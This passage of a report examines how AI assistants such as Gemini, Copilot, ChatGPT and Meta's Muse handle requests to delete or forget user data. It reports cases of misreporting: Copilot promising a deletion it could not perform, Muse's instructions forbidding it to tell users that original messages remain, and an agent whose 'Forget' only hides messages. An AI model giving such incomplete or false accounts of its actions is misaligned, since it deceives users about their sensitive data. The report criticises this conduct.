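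Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, so the Gemini test used real deletion. The user had said "I live in Paris" and then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She deleted the statement about Paris, the question about the river, and Gemini's replies to both. No remaining message contained the word "Paris", but Gemini's other replies still mentioned swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that requested a preferred city, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered Paris. Nobody involved in the test was in France, so the model couldn't have taken the answer from the user's location.

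The Copilot and Gemini failures need different remedies. With Copilot, the company could have deleted the original message along with the memory, or at least kept the assistant from promising something it couldn't do. With Gemini, the original message was gone, but the software would have had to trace the replies that depended on it. If Dana deleted "I have epilepsy" from Gemini, a reply recommending neurologists would remain.

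Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies. They acknowledged her reports and her planned publication date, but her paper mentions no explanation or fix from any of them.

These demonstrations show that the failures were possible in current products under ordinary use, with no attacker or special access. Each demonstration is a single example, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

### What "forget" means in Meta's Muse

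In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can read a user's email and Instagram messages. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the assistant's internal instructions, which users can find through its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people in the user's life, including how they met, what they have in common and what they argue about. Every night, it also analyses the day's conversations and tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated.

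Meta told TIME that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things. But TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. Muse's instructions forbid it from telling users that their "original messages may remain visible in the chat", or from presenting this as a failure to erase something. A user who asks Muse to forget that she has epilepsy could therefore reasonably believe that no copy remains.

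This is worse than a missing feature because Meta's instructions don't warn users, when they most need to know, that they may have to delete the same fact in several places. OpenAI's help pages do give this warning.

A similar claim appears in WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from Mozilla and the research institute Mila. It mentions an investigation into a personal agent whose "Forget" hides messages from the user without erasing them, but it doesn't name the product. It may refer to an assistant other than Muse, since TIME reports that Muse may leave the messages in view. Hiding messages is more harmful than leaving them in view, because a user who can still see a message may notice that it wasn't deleted.

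To forget something fully, Muse also has to delete information stored outside the user's files. Each assistant runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and Meta states that no other user's agent can access it. However, the instructions tell agents to remove names and other identifying details from what they learn and then share the lessons. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole instead of passing them directly between machines. If Dana later tells Muse to forget something, erasing it from her machine wouldn't delete a lesson that Meta had already received.

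People who don't use Muse have even less control. If Dana mentions her brother's depression in an email, her assistant may add it to a page about him. He has no Muse account where he could ask to have that detail removed, and he may not know the page exists.

### What the companies' deletion controls cover

ChatGPT has the most detailed deletion terms, which *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's help page. The option "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the memory summary but not past chats. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

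Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't necessarily delete the memory saved from it, and the 30 days for which OpenAI can keep a log of a deleted memory begin only when the user deletes the memory itself. These terms are less favourable to the user than Rojas's headline suggests, which is that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat. Suppose Dana deletes her chat about epilepsy on 1 June but doesn't notice and delete the saved memory until 1 July. ChatGPT could use the diagnosis throughout June, and OpenAI could keep a log of the deleted memory until 31 July. A court can extend these periods, as the 2025 preservation order did.

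According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot follows the same retention rules as an organisation's email, chats and documents. An employer that has to keep email for seven years might therefore keep what Copilot remembers about an employee for just as long, even if she deletes it from her own view. The rules could also help her by making old memories expire when old emails do.

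Microsoft also records memory updates in an audit log. Microsoft aims to let organisations trace a memory from the content Copilot processed, to what it saved, to the later interactions the memory influenced. Microsoft offers the log for investigating attacks, but thorough deletion needs the same kind of record. If the log also stores what each memory contained, the information has to be deleted from the log too.

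| Product | What a user can remove | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A whole chat, or information in the memory summary | A memory made from a deleted chat; the chat behind a deleted memory; logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A whole chat, or one saved memory | The chat behind a deleted memory; anything the employer's rules retain |
| Gemini | A whole chat, or one prompt | Other replies that reveal what the prompt said |
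| Muse | A specific thing, by asking Muse to forget it | The original message; lessons already shared with Meta |

Gemini offers the finest control over chats, but its deletion isn't necessarily the most complete. Deleting an entire chat in Gemini would also have removed the replies about the Seine and the Louvre, but the user would have lost the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic is harder to place in this comparison because its best-documented safeguard, Claude's default of not saving health topics, applies before anything is stored. If the default works, Dana has no diagnosis to delete from Claude's memory, though her original chat is a separate record. Zaman and Hoque couldn't audit Claude as they had audited ChatGPT because they found no memory field in the data exported from Claude or Gemini.

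The terms Rojas quotes cover chats, memories and logs, but not models already trained on them. Opting out of training before sharing a fact is therefore a much safer way to keep it out of the weights than deleting the chat later.

Companies describe their products in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. According to the Mozilla and Mila press release, providers scatter the relevant details across privacy policies, technical documents and promotional pages. Mila has published a template, the Agent Memory System Card, for stating in one place what a system remembers, how information enters and leaves it, where it is stored and what users can delete. The template could make gaps in a company's deletion terms obvious, but it can't show whether the company follows those terms.

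### What outsiders can and can't check

People who donated their ChatGPT data may differ from other users, so what ChatGPT saved for them may not be typical. Zannettou and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Participants in both studies had to be willing to share their histories and able to export them. Someone with an embarrassing illness might decline to donate, or delete the relevant chats first, which would make sensitive memories look rarer than they are.

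Both studies reconstructed memories from the chat logs instead of reading the current memory store, which also limits what they can show about deletion. If a user had deleted a chat but ChatGPT had kept the memory made from it, neither study would have counted that memory. But they could have counted a memory that the user had already deleted, because its text was still in the log of the chat that produced it. Dana would have to worry about that copy too, since deleting the saved memory wouldn't necessarily remove the same sentence from the chat log.

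Products also change faster than researchers can study them. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had replaced the visible list of memories with a general summary as the default. Users can switch back to the list, but as far as Zaman and Hoque know, the export no longer contains the individual memories. Their figures therefore describe a system that many users no longer have, and researchers can't repeat the audit in the same way on the new one.

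Users may not notice when new memories are saved, either. In Zaman and Hoque's own trials, ChatGPT didn't always show its "memory updated" notice when it saved something.

Testing from outside can prove that deletion failed, but as the MemCut experiments showed, an assistant's silence is poor evidence that deletion worked. By writing "Paris", Gemini proved that information about the city had survived. If it had left the city blank, the information might have been gone, or Gemini might not have used it.

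European users can request copies of their data before and after a deletion, but a missing fact in the second copy shows only that the company didn't include it. Muse's file browser allows a slightly better check. After telling Muse to forget her epilepsy, Dana could open the page about herself and see whether the diagnosis was still there. She still couldn't inspect backups or anything that had left her virtual machine. Only someone with access to Meta's servers, such as an independent auditor or a regulator, could do that.
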